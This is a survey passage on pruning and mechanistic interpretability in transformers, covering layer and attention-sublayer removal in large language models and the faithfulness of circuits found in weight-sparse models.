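The greater-than task relies more directly on MLPs. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that a few attention heads pass on the starting year and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. Removing neurons should therefore remove the computation, and accuracy fell to 0.2% when magnitude pruning removed 30% of them. Removing half the heads by magnitude, a comparable cut of 14 million weights, left accuracy at 53.5%.

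The paper's results for individual heads on this task are harder to use because only one of the six heads it treats as the circuit, 9.1, is among the seven in Hanna and colleagues' main circuit. The accuracies don't depend on this choice of heads.

### How far the results go

These results come from one small model and one random seed, so each random mask is a single draw. A different draw might have spared the early heads or removed more of the late ones. Larger models may also compensate differently for removed heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that other parts of GPT-2 XL partly made up for the loss of ten heads that retrieve earlier information.

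The reporting also has smaller problems. The paper reports testing IOI on 300 sentences, but no number of correct answers out of 300 gives 94.8%. The companion study reports the same accuracy on 1,000 prompts. Its list of IOI heads also includes only 22 of Wang and colleagues' 26, and both papers count head 10.6, originally classed as a backup, as a name mover. Using the original grouping might change some of the totals by role, but not the attention figures for heads 9.6 and 9.9.

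## Removing whole layers from large language models

In 2024, researchers removed up to half the layers of some large models with little effect on multiple-choice tests. This is surprising because removing a layer changes the input of every later layer, and changed inputs can do damage even when only neurons are removed. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons, the attention heads remained but began to favour the wrong name because their inputs had changed. The 2024 results suggested that deep layers do very little, but later tests, especially of mathematics and written answers, have changed that interpretation.

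### How a model can survive

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, explain the result by the residual stream. If x_ℓ is the stream when it enters layer ℓ, and f_ℓ is what the layer's two sublayers add to it, then

x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ)

With layer ℓ removed, layer ℓ + 1 receives x_ℓ instead of x_(ℓ+1), the input it was trained on. If layer ℓ changed the residual stream only slightly, layer ℓ + 1 produces nearly the same output as before. An error that starts early passes through more layers, so Gromov and colleagues expected removing shallow layers to do more damage than removing deep ones.

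(This is a stricter test than the circuits in GPT-2 that skip a run of layers, since those layers still run on a corrupted prompt.)

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity. Earlier work had found that image networks with residual connections also tolerated losing a layer, while those without them failed. This supports the explanation that residual connections carry earlier layers' results past the deleted layer.

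### Measuring how much a layer changes

To choose which layers to remove, Gromov and colleagues compare the stream before and after a run of n layers, using the angle between the two vectors:

d(x_ℓ, x_(ℓ+n)) = (1/π) · arccos( x_ℓ · x_(ℓ+n) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_(ℓ+n)‖) )

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. The vectors come from the last token of each text, the only one whose vector depends on the whole text. The method averages the distance over many texts and removes the run of layers with the smallest average.

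*On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) used the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output to choose which layers to remove. Many later methods score each layer separately as 1 minus this similarity, a measure often called Block Influence.

A low score means the layer changed the stream's direction very little, which can happen even if the layer adds a large vector. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 20, the distance is 0.15, but if it has length 200, the distance is only 0.016. In many current models the stream grows with depth, so a deep layer can score far lower than a shallow one that adds a vector of the same length. Later layers may still depend on the small change.

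The angle also doesn't measure changes in length. A layer that doubled the stream without changing its direction would score 0, but removing it would make everything the later layers add twice as large relative to the stream.

### The case against deep layers

Gromov and colleagues removed layers from seven models in the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, which had 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. They then retrained the models lightly, a step they call healing, on 164 or 328 million tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. For this they used QLoRA, which stores the existing weights at low precision, freezes them and trains small added matrices.

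Removing layers barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, until accuracy fell abruptly to the level of guessing. This happened once 45–55% of the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing shifted these thresholds only slightly.

Without healing, the loss on next-token prediction jumped at about the same point where the MMLU scores dropped. With healing, it rose slowly and steadily, so the healed models were already getting worse at predicting text while their MMLU scores barely moved.

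The smallest distances were mostly between deep layers, although the last layer changed the stream a great deal. This suggested the simpler rule of removing the deepest layers except the last. With healing, this rule worked almost as well as choosing layers by distance. Gromov and colleagues concluded that either current training makes poor use of the deeper layers or models store knowledge in the shallow layers.

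Without healing, however, the simple rule did badly even when it removed few layers, so those layers must have contributed to the model's performance.

In the same paper, any amount of pruning made Llama-2-70B worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Its MMLU score held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. Gromov and colleagues took this as early evidence that deep layers matter for reasoning rather than for long answers as such. But the unpruned model scored only about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning, compared with 69% without it, so this test is weak evidence about tasks where writing out the steps helps.

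### The same questions scored differently

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that the scoring method alone can change which layers look important. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two methods compare the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, and the third requires the model to write its answer.

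Only the earliest layers mattered much when answers were scored by probability, but removing middle or deep layers also caused substantial drops when the model had to write its answer. Some of these drops may have come from models that could still pick out the right option but no longer stated it in the expected form.

The task mattered as well. All three of these results are for Llama-3.1-8B, scored by probability:

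- On HellaSwag, removing an early layer cost up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late one cost almost nothing.
- On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, the largest loss was only 6 points, but the losses extended into the middle layers.
- On a task of looking up the value that belongs to a key, the first few layers cost up to 80 points and the rest almost nothing.

Gromov and colleagues found immediate harm, but they removed runs of consecutive layers from a different model. Removing a run can do harm even when removing any one of its layers does not, so their finding may not contradict the HellaSwag result.

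On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points in the worst cases, and removing layer 6, 23 or 35 caused large drops. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies on middle and deep layers. But layer 6 is fairly shallow, and layer 35 is the last of the model's 36, which Gromov and colleagues had already advised keeping. The result is stronger evidence that certain layers are essential for this task than that deep layers in general are.

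The effect of removing a layer also varied by model. In the older LLaMA-1 7B, the lookup task also depended on layers 8 and 10. Song and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on the output of a DeepSeek reasoning model. This training raised the GSM8K score and meant that removing deep layers did slightly less harm, but both versions could still lose 60 points or more when a shallow or middle layer was removed.

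### Longer reasoning

Recent models often do better on hard problems when they can write more before answering. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gain survives the removal of layers. They used Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models trained for long reasoning, with reasoning limits ranging from 512 to 8,192 tokens. They tested the models on 500 competition problems (MATH500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest (AIME24). They compared three methods: removing the layers with the lowest Block Influence, removing the deepest layers, and merging neighbouring layers.

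With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still improved when it reasoned for longer, and it roughly matched the full model on GPQA Diamond. With two or three layers removed, its accuracy dropped sharply and stayed nearly flat however long it reasoned. The smaller s1.1-7B did substantially worse with one layer removed, and with two removed, longer reasoning didn't help or even hurt its performance.

Generating several answers helped only partly. The pruned Qwen3-8B was still less likely than the full model to solve an AIME24 problem at least once when given up to 32 attempts.

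According to the paper's introduction, accuracy on AIME24 collapses after removing a single layer, but this is too strong as a general description of Qwen3-8B. Averaged over the three methods, the model without one layer still solved 43% to 48% of the problems at the largest limit.

Many pruned models got stuck repeating themselves. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least ten times. Removing one layer chosen by Block Influence raised the share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B from 10% to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. When layers were merged instead, the model looped no more than the full model, so loops can't be the whole explanation.

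Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops but did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning. Training all the weights on 10,000 solutions worked best. It helped the models missing two or three layers, but they still performed far worse than the original model, and the gap widened as the token limit rose. Larger-scale retraining might do better.

Removing each layer in turn also showed that almost every one contributed to performance on AIME24. The test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so small differences between layers mean little.

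### Arithmetic and brackets

A drop on GSM8K could come from faulty arithmetic, poor planning or incoherent text. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, generally skipping the first, and tested the pruned models on GSM8K, HumanEval+ (writing short programs) and XSUM (summarising news articles).

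Removing a single layer could sharply reduce performance in mathematics or programming, but the position of that layer varied with the model and the task. Some early layers in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama could be removed with almost no effect on performance. Summaries remained good unless removing the layer damaged the model's writing in general. The Qwen result is especially hard to reconcile with the simple view that shallow layers are useful and deep ones are not.

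To test arithmetic without reasoning or long answers, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy and the probability of the right digit, so looping and formatting errors do not fully explain the damage. Most of the layers that mattered here were also ones whose removal hurt performance on GSM8K.

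Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused it to write many programs with unbalanced brackets. Removing layer 24 from Mistral made its text much more repetitive but did not lower its task scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it began rambling.

Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the models on answers written by the full model. Across the three models, accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning, and retraining raised it only to 51.1%. For Llama pruned by Block Influence, retraining restored about 91% of the full model's performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on written tasks.

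Even training all the weights on GSM8K's training problems did not fully restore accuracy. Llama recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model, and Qwen from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%.

Two efforts with more retraining did not close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues tested a released version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been retrained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed. After further tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) describes removing between 4 and 26 layers from an 8-billion-parameter model and then training on 126 billion tokens. Scores fell significantly in mathematics and programming but hardly at all on knowledge tests.

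### Attention and MLP sublayers

A mask can also remove a layer's attention and MLP separately. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) scored each sublayer by 1 minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after it, then removed the lowest-scoring sublayers in a single step. The table gives mean scores on eight multiple-choice or yes/no tasks, without retraining.

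| Removed | Llama-2-13B (40 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 4 whole layers | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| 4 MLPs | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 4 attention sublayers | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| 8 whole layers | 60.7 | 58.6 |
| 8 MLPs | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| 12 attention sublayers | not given | 67.3 |
| 16 attention sublayers | 66.1 | not given |

Removing eight attention sublayers barely lowered the score, while removing eight MLPs lowered it by 6 points in one model and 17 in the other. But an MLP in Llama-2-13B has about twice as many weights as an attention sublayer, so it is fairer to compare the score after removing 16 attention sublayers (66.1) with the score after removing 8 MLPs (61.9). Removing attention still lowers the score less, but the gap is smaller. No such comparison is possible in Mistral-7B, because eight MLPs have more weights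 than all 32 attention sublayers combined.

Models can lose only some of their attention sublayers without a large drop in performance. Removing 12 of Llama-3-8B's 32 attention sublayers lowered its average score on four tasks from 67.6 to 65.8, and removing 16 lowered it to 55.4. Removing 32 of the 80 in the 70-billion-parameter version did not lower its average score.

High similarity may have little to do with what a sublayer has learned. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, the published version of the work, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same redundancy in the attention of models with random weights. They attribute it partly to how little attention adds to the residual stream. *GatePrune* (2025) proposes instead that deeper attention sublayers learn to suppress their own output during training. Both explanations could be true,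 but the random models show that a low score alone is not evidence that training left a sublayer idle.

At each step, *FinerCut* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries removing each remaining attention or MLP sublayer and drops the one whose removal changes the model's predicted probabilities least. It removed 34 of the 80 attention sublayers in Llama-3-70B while keeping 99% of the performance. With the same search, removing attention and MLP sublayers separately gave better results than removing whole layers.

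At 25% removal, the search took out all the attention between layers 40 and 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in this part of the model, many MLPs in a row process what one attention sublayer has gathered. But to save time, the search considered only the last 60% of layers when removing up to 40% of them. This restriction partly explains why the removable attention the search found lies deep in the model.

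### Explanations and confidence

Two models can have the same accuracy but reach their answers differently. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, looked for such differences after removing up to 16 attention sublayers from five models with four to eight billion parameters. They used eight datasets of questions, sentiment judgements and inferences between sentences.

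Removing eight sublayers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 points. The paper mentions one exception, but its table contains others, and removing only four sublayers lowered Mistral's accuracy on one set of film reviews by 11 points.

The explanations in this study are lists of the words that matter most to an answer. Two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, produce them by changing the input and observing the model's response. Tropeano and colleagues call an explanation faithful if the listed words drive the prediction. This is different from the faithfulness of a circuit. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the average drop in the model's confidence when they delete the top 10% to 50% of the words. Another, sufficiency, is the drop when they keep only those words, so a lower score is better.

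These measures often changed when accuracy didn't. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, removing one attention sublayer from Llama-3-8B left accuracy at 82%, but comprehensiveness with LIME fell from 0.384 to 0.088. When four sublayers were removed, comprehensiveness was back up to 0.342. On another set of film reviews, removing four sublayers from Mistral raised accuracy from 69% to 77% but lowered comprehensiveness from 0.110 to 0.042.

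Both measures depend on confidence, so a model that becomes less confident overall will tend to score lower even if it uses the same words. The lists for the full and pruned models generally overlapped less as more sublayers were removed, which is some more direct evidence of a change.

The study also measured calibration, which is whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. The usual measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This gap tended to widen in the Mistral and Llama models as they lost attention sublayers, but it narrowed in the Qwen models on sentiment tasks. Sublayers that seem unnecessary by accuracy can therefore affect a model's confidence.

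### Why layer scores do not add up

Let D(A) be the rise in loss from removing layer A alone. For two layers,

D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B) + I(A, B)

where I is their interaction. It is positive if either layer can stand in for the other, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do for the name movers. It is negative if, for example, layer B mainly corrects something that layer A writes. Removing only B then leaves the error in place, while removing both may do little harm.

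He and colleagues found that a model can score higher when more of it is removed. Llama-2-13B scored 48.2% on MMLU with 16 attention sublayers removed and 51.5% with 20 removed. The removal order was fixed in advance, so the 20 included the original 16. Mistral also did better with eight whole layers removed than with only eight MLPs removed, though the two masks may have affected different layers.

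In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) give an example in which removing the two layers with the best individual scores does not give the lowest perplexity. Removing layer 27, 10 or 11 alone gave perplexities of 14.985, 14.992 and 15.015, the three lowest for any single layer. Removing layers 27 and 10 together gave 15.454, but removing 10 and 11 gave 15.428. Recalculating the scores after the first removal did not help, because layer 27 was already gone. The difference is tiny here, but it can grow as more layers are removed.

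A model with 32 layers has only 496 pairs of layers, few enough to test them all, but about 10.5 million ways to remove eight. Ding and colleagues therefore measured a sample of masks and trained a small network to predict the results for the rest. They used its predictions to estimate each layer's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over many combinations of other layers.

With nine layers removed from Llama-3-8B, the Shapley method gave a perplexity of 45 on Wikipedia text, compared with 64 for rescoring after every removal and about 2,550 for scoring once by Block Influence. With 12 removed, however, it did worse than rescoring, at 305 compared with 127. A Shapley value is a single number for each layer, averaged over many combinations of layers, so it can't show how the layer behaves in a particular combination.

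Scores of this kind also tend to underestimate the importance of the first and last layers. According to *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), pruning software therefore usually keeps the first four and last two layers regardless of their scores.

### Skipped or idle

If removing a layer leaves a model's score unchanged, the layer was unnecessary for that test, with that scoring method and those other layers present. Proving that the layer does nothing would require showing that its removal has no effect on any input, even when other layers are missing too. The evidence on deep layers falls well short of this. Many layers that can be removed without lowering MMLU scores still affect next-token loss, arithmetic or confidence.

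A good score after healing is even weaker evidence, for the same reason as with BERT's retrained subnetworks. A bad score is also ambiguous, because the next layer may have failed only because its input was unfamiliar. Replacing the layer's output with its average, instead of removing the layer, would help rule this out.

Like the 72 switches in BERT, layer-level masks have the advantage of containing little information. Choosing which eight of 32 layers to remove takes only about 23 bits, so if the pruned model can still do a task without retraining, the remaining 24 layers almost certainly already contained what the task requires. But those layers hold about three quarters of the weights, so the mask does little to narrow down which weights the task depends on.

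Removing a whole layer can't show which parts of it matter. When Song and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the last layer of Qwen3-8B, a few of the removals lowered the GSM8K score by up to 60 points, while most had almost no effect. Parts of a layer can also work against each other. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both a name mover head and a negative name mover head, and removing the layer shows only the combined effect of all its heads and its MLP.

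## Circuits in transformers trained with few weights

The models in the previous sections were trained normally, so nearly all their weights are nonzero and one neuron may take part in many unrelated tasks. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero, then used node masks to find a circuit for each of 20 small programming tasks.

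Training transformers with few weights is meant to reduce superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Concepts are harder to spread this way when each neuron connects to only a few residual channels.

The remaining weights in these models were trained without the missing ones, whereas a weight-level mask removes weights from a finished model. Training with few weights therefore avoids a problem seen in random networks, where a mask can create a function that the original model lacked. The node mask that then cuts the trained model down to a circuit could still create such a function.

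### Weights first, then nodes

At each training step, AdamW, a standard optimiser, updates every weight, including those at zero. The procedure then keeps the same share of weights in every matrix, choosing the largest, and resets the rest to zero. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to be kept. The share kept falls from 100% to its target over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it ends at about 1 in 1,000.

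The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each node location. One part of each model, a table of how often each token follows each other token, stays dense so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise these frequencies.

The training data is Python code, and each task is to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. The mask has one switch per node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to one residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

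Each switch has an adjustable number τ between −1 and 1. The node is on if τ is above 0 and off otherwise. To give gradient descent a slope to follow, Gao and colleagues use that of the sigmoid σ from the hard concrete formula:

σ(τ) · (1 − σ(τ))

At a temperature of 1, this gradient is 0.25 at τ = 0 and 0.20 at τ = −1, so a node that is off can still come back. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. A final search finds the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. The hard concrete method did no better at pruning when tested.

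A node that is off outputs its average over the pretraining text. Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences similar to the task's, which preserves whatever those sentences share. With the pretraining average, the circuit has to supply that shared information itself. Gao and colleagues rejected corrupted inputs for the same reason. In one of their tasks, the model must tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. A corrupted prompt would already supply the name, so the circuit could leave out the part that copies it.

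### Smaller circuits at a high price

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model with the same pretraining loss. This held at every level of task loss tested.

The figure counts edges, which favours sparse models. If ten neurons can each read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. The factor of 16 therefore reflects both any reduction in the number of nodes and the smaller number of weights between them.

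Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit's nodes are necessary by replacing only those nodes' activations with their averages and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance dropped severely, so the model needs those nodes for the task, but this doesn't show that they do the same job in the full model as in the circuit.

The search for circuits ran 256 pruning jobs with different settings for each combination of model and task, and the early ones generally gave poor results. Each reported circuit size is therefore the best result of a long search.

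The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding weights while keeping the nonzero count fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

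In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers describes having to train new models as a downside that they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

Gao and colleagues also studied an existing dense model by training a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate between the two models' activations. They changed the value of a channel that tracked quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote after an opening double quote. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect. Because training had pushed the two models to match, this doesn't establish that the dense model would have an equally simple circuit on its own.

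### Closing a string

The clearest circuit decides whether a Python string that began with (" or (' should end with a double or a single quote. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the embedding of the opening token. Together they write to two residual channels. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it marks where a string opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
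2. A head in layer 10 uses the marker as its key and the type as its value. The last token of the string has a constant positive query, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the type. The copied value then raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the query is constant. Fixing it at one value over the entire pretraining text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

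The head's output kept its meaning outside the task. On ordinary code, it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The paper notes that this node was chosen as a good example and that others are less clean.

### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to close a list with either one bracket or two. In the circuit, the embedding of each opening bracket activates a detector in an attention head in layer 2. The head's query is nearly zero, so the head attends equally to every token and outputs the detector's average activation over the text so far. This average serves as a measure of nesting depth. A second head, in layer 4, thresholds the average to produce two closing brackets when it is high enough.

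An average depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. A nested list with two opening brackets among 20 tokens averages 0.1, and a flat list of the same length averages 0.05. If the nested list grows to 200 tokens, its average falls to 0.01, well below the flat list's 0.05. The model should therefore start to close long nested lists with only one bracket.

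Gao and colleagues tested this on the full, unmasked model, which did fail on longer lists. As the lists grew, the depth channel's activation fell and errors rose correspondingly. They also correctly predicted that a stray opening bracket in a comment above a flat list would make the model close the list twice.

This is much better evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit predicted mistakes that the unpruned model makes on inputs the mask search never used. The explanation is still a simplification, since it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, and the researchers rescaled two nodes to compensate. They justify this by showing that the omitted parts were largely redundant. For example, an attention sublayer in layer 3 also writes to the depth channel. Replacing what it writes there with a linear function of layer 2's output raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 per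 token, compared with 0.004 for setting it to zero.

The researchers chose three circuits to examine by hand because these looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The third, for the set-or-string task, was only partly interpretable.

### A replication on short stories

In February 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong repeated the experiment with smaller models and found reasons to distrust the circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained one dense and three sparse two-layer transformers on simple English stories. The post studies three tasks:

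- pronouns, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he"
- a simplified form of IOI, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
- whether a sentence should end with a question mark or a full stop

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't come only from counting edges. But the models did not all have the same number of nonzero weights, so the comparison is less controlled than the original.

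Drori's replication also changed the value that replaces removed nodes. Zeros usually gave much smaller circuits than averages, so Drori used them for the rest of the work. A commenter on the post reported generally finding the opposite in their own experiments. The problems described below come from this variant of the original method, and the post doesn't include the same tests with averages. Drori writes in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

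### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, so "when rita went to the woods," should be followed by "when". A model would not learn this rule from ordinary English. Yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the target word out of the whole vocabulary.

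The model presumably already had nodes that distinguish male from female names, and others that raise the scores of "when" and "is", so the mask only had to keep a combination that connected them. A two-layer model with 1,024 residual channels and the usual proportions has about 22,500 nodes, from which a mask can select roughly 10^98 different sets of 30.

This test resembles the control tasks proposed for probes, in which words get arbitrary labels. It provides a baseline for judging circuit size, which the comparison between sparse and dense models does not. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, a third as many as the nonsense task. This is some evidence that the model's own structure helped with the real task. But judging by this test alone, a 30-node circuit that does a task well could be entirely a product of the search.

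### Parts that work differently after pruning

In one circuit for the pronoun task, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit omits the head's query and key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so their average over the sentence mostly contains information about the name.

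The circuit therefore shows what the head moves but omits how it finds the name. Using averages instead of zeros would not necessarily help. If every query and key node is fixed at its average, all tokens have the same key and attention is uniform again. The same gap exists in the small IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2, where a head seems to count names by averaging.

Uniform attention is not always an artefact. The bracket-counting circuit also relies on it, and errors on long lists gave independent evidence that the full model averages.

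Some nodes also changed their meaning. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the full model | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A node in layer 0, IOI | positive on male names | negative on female names |
| An attention output in layer 1, IOI | at the last token, doesn't depend on the first name | indicates the gender of the first name |
| An MLP output in layer 1, questions | doesn't distinguish questions at the last token | negative on questions, near zero otherwise |

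The change in the layer 0 node may be fairly mild. The node's value is higher for male names than for female ones in both models, so pruning seems to have shifted its values without reversing the distinction. The changes in the other two nodes are more serious, because these nodes carry information in the circuit that they don't carry in the full model at the point where the answer is needed.

The same problem appeared in GPT-2 when Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed MLP neurons and the name mover heads began to favour the wrong name. They pruned without regard to the task, and the change hurt performance. A mask trained on a task can instead select changes that improve performance.

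Gao and colleagues considered the risk that averages push a model into unusual states. They argued that this should hurt performance much more often than help it, so it was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. That may be true of a typical set of removed nodes, but the search looks for the sets with the lowest loss, so it is likely to find even rare cases where the unusual state helps.

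### Different seeds, different rules

Drori then tested whether circuits behave like the full model on slightly different prompts. In the simplified IOI task, all the prompts used for pruning had two names of opposite gender, so they could be solved equally well by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

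The full model, with 3,072 residual channels, was right 89% of the time when the two names had opposite genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so it must mostly follow the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits followed the second name and gave the right pronoun almost no probability.

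These circuits arise partly because nothing in the prompts favours the right rule. Including names of the same gender would probably remove many of them, but a researcher can't anticipate every pair of rules that a set of prompts fails to separate. The second name may also have some influence in the full model, which would explain why the model does slightly worse when the genders match. A circuit that follows only the second name might then isolate a real but minor influence.

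Chen and colleagues, in their work on alternative circuits, count two circuits as equally faithful if both stay within a set tolerance on prompts drawn from the task. Circuits that follow opposite rules can all meet this definition. The prompts define what "the same task" means, and 77 circuits that agree on one set of prompts can disagree on another.

### How LayerNorm amplifies a small circuit

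One reason so few nodes can be enough lies in LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream just before the model computes its output. The effect works as follows:

1. Pruning turns off most nodes, so the sublayers add less to the residual stream and its values become smaller.
2. The final LayerNorm divides the stream by its size. A smaller stream means dividing by a smaller number.
3. Whatever the remaining nodes wrote therefore counts for more than it did in the full model.

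Suppose 40 nodes in the full model each write 0.5 towards the right answer, and the residual stream has a size of 20. After LayerNorm, their combined contribution is 40 × 0.5 / 20 = 1. If the circuit keeps only four of these nodes and the stream shrinks to 2, their contribution is still 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 1. The circuit then appears to explain the answer fully, though it contains only a tenth of the nodes that produced the answer in the full model.

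Drori found that the stream was indeed smaller in pruned models. To block the effect, Drori froze LayerNorm by running the full model on the same text, saving the numbers by which each LayerNorm divides, and using them in the pruned model. In the example, the four nodes would then contribute only 2 / 20 = 0.1. As expected, the circuits became much larger at a given loss.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the model with 3,072 channels, they did better on names of the same gender, but in the one with 1,024 channels they did worse. Drori found this surprising and suggests that all 100 runs may have shared lucky or unlucky pruning settings, since the settings were tuned only once per model and task.

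Replacing removed nodes with their averages should shrink the residual stream less than replacing them with zeros, because the nodes still add a constant. But in the original method, Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to the model's final scores after pruning, because the circuits' probabilities were often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. The scale can amplify a circuit's output even with LayerNorm frozen. If a few nodes contribute 0.1 where the full model has 1, multiplying the scores by ten makes up the difference.

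### The model or the pruning method

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. The distinction is fair, because the failures all concern what the node mask does to a trained model. But the main evidence for sparse training is the size of the circuits, and the same kind of mask produced them. If a small circuit can misrepresent the model, small circuits don't prove that the model's own mechanisms are small. Drori recommends finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still do better.

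Such a measure is hard to find. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was removed from the full model, then counted how many of the top 20 each circuit contained. All the circuits scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on nearly every input and had no apparent meaning, so they may only keep activations in their normal range.

In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set single MLP weights to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. In one of Drori's models, for instance, a weight mattered mainly around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

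To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then remove it only where the rule applies. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.001. If keeping it only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.0002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If keeping it only at the other positions leaves a rise of 0.0009, those positions account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 with a rule that applies to no more than half of all positions.

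The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only those that passed reliably on ten samples of text not used to write the rule.

| Model | Same text | New text, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2 | 1.5 |
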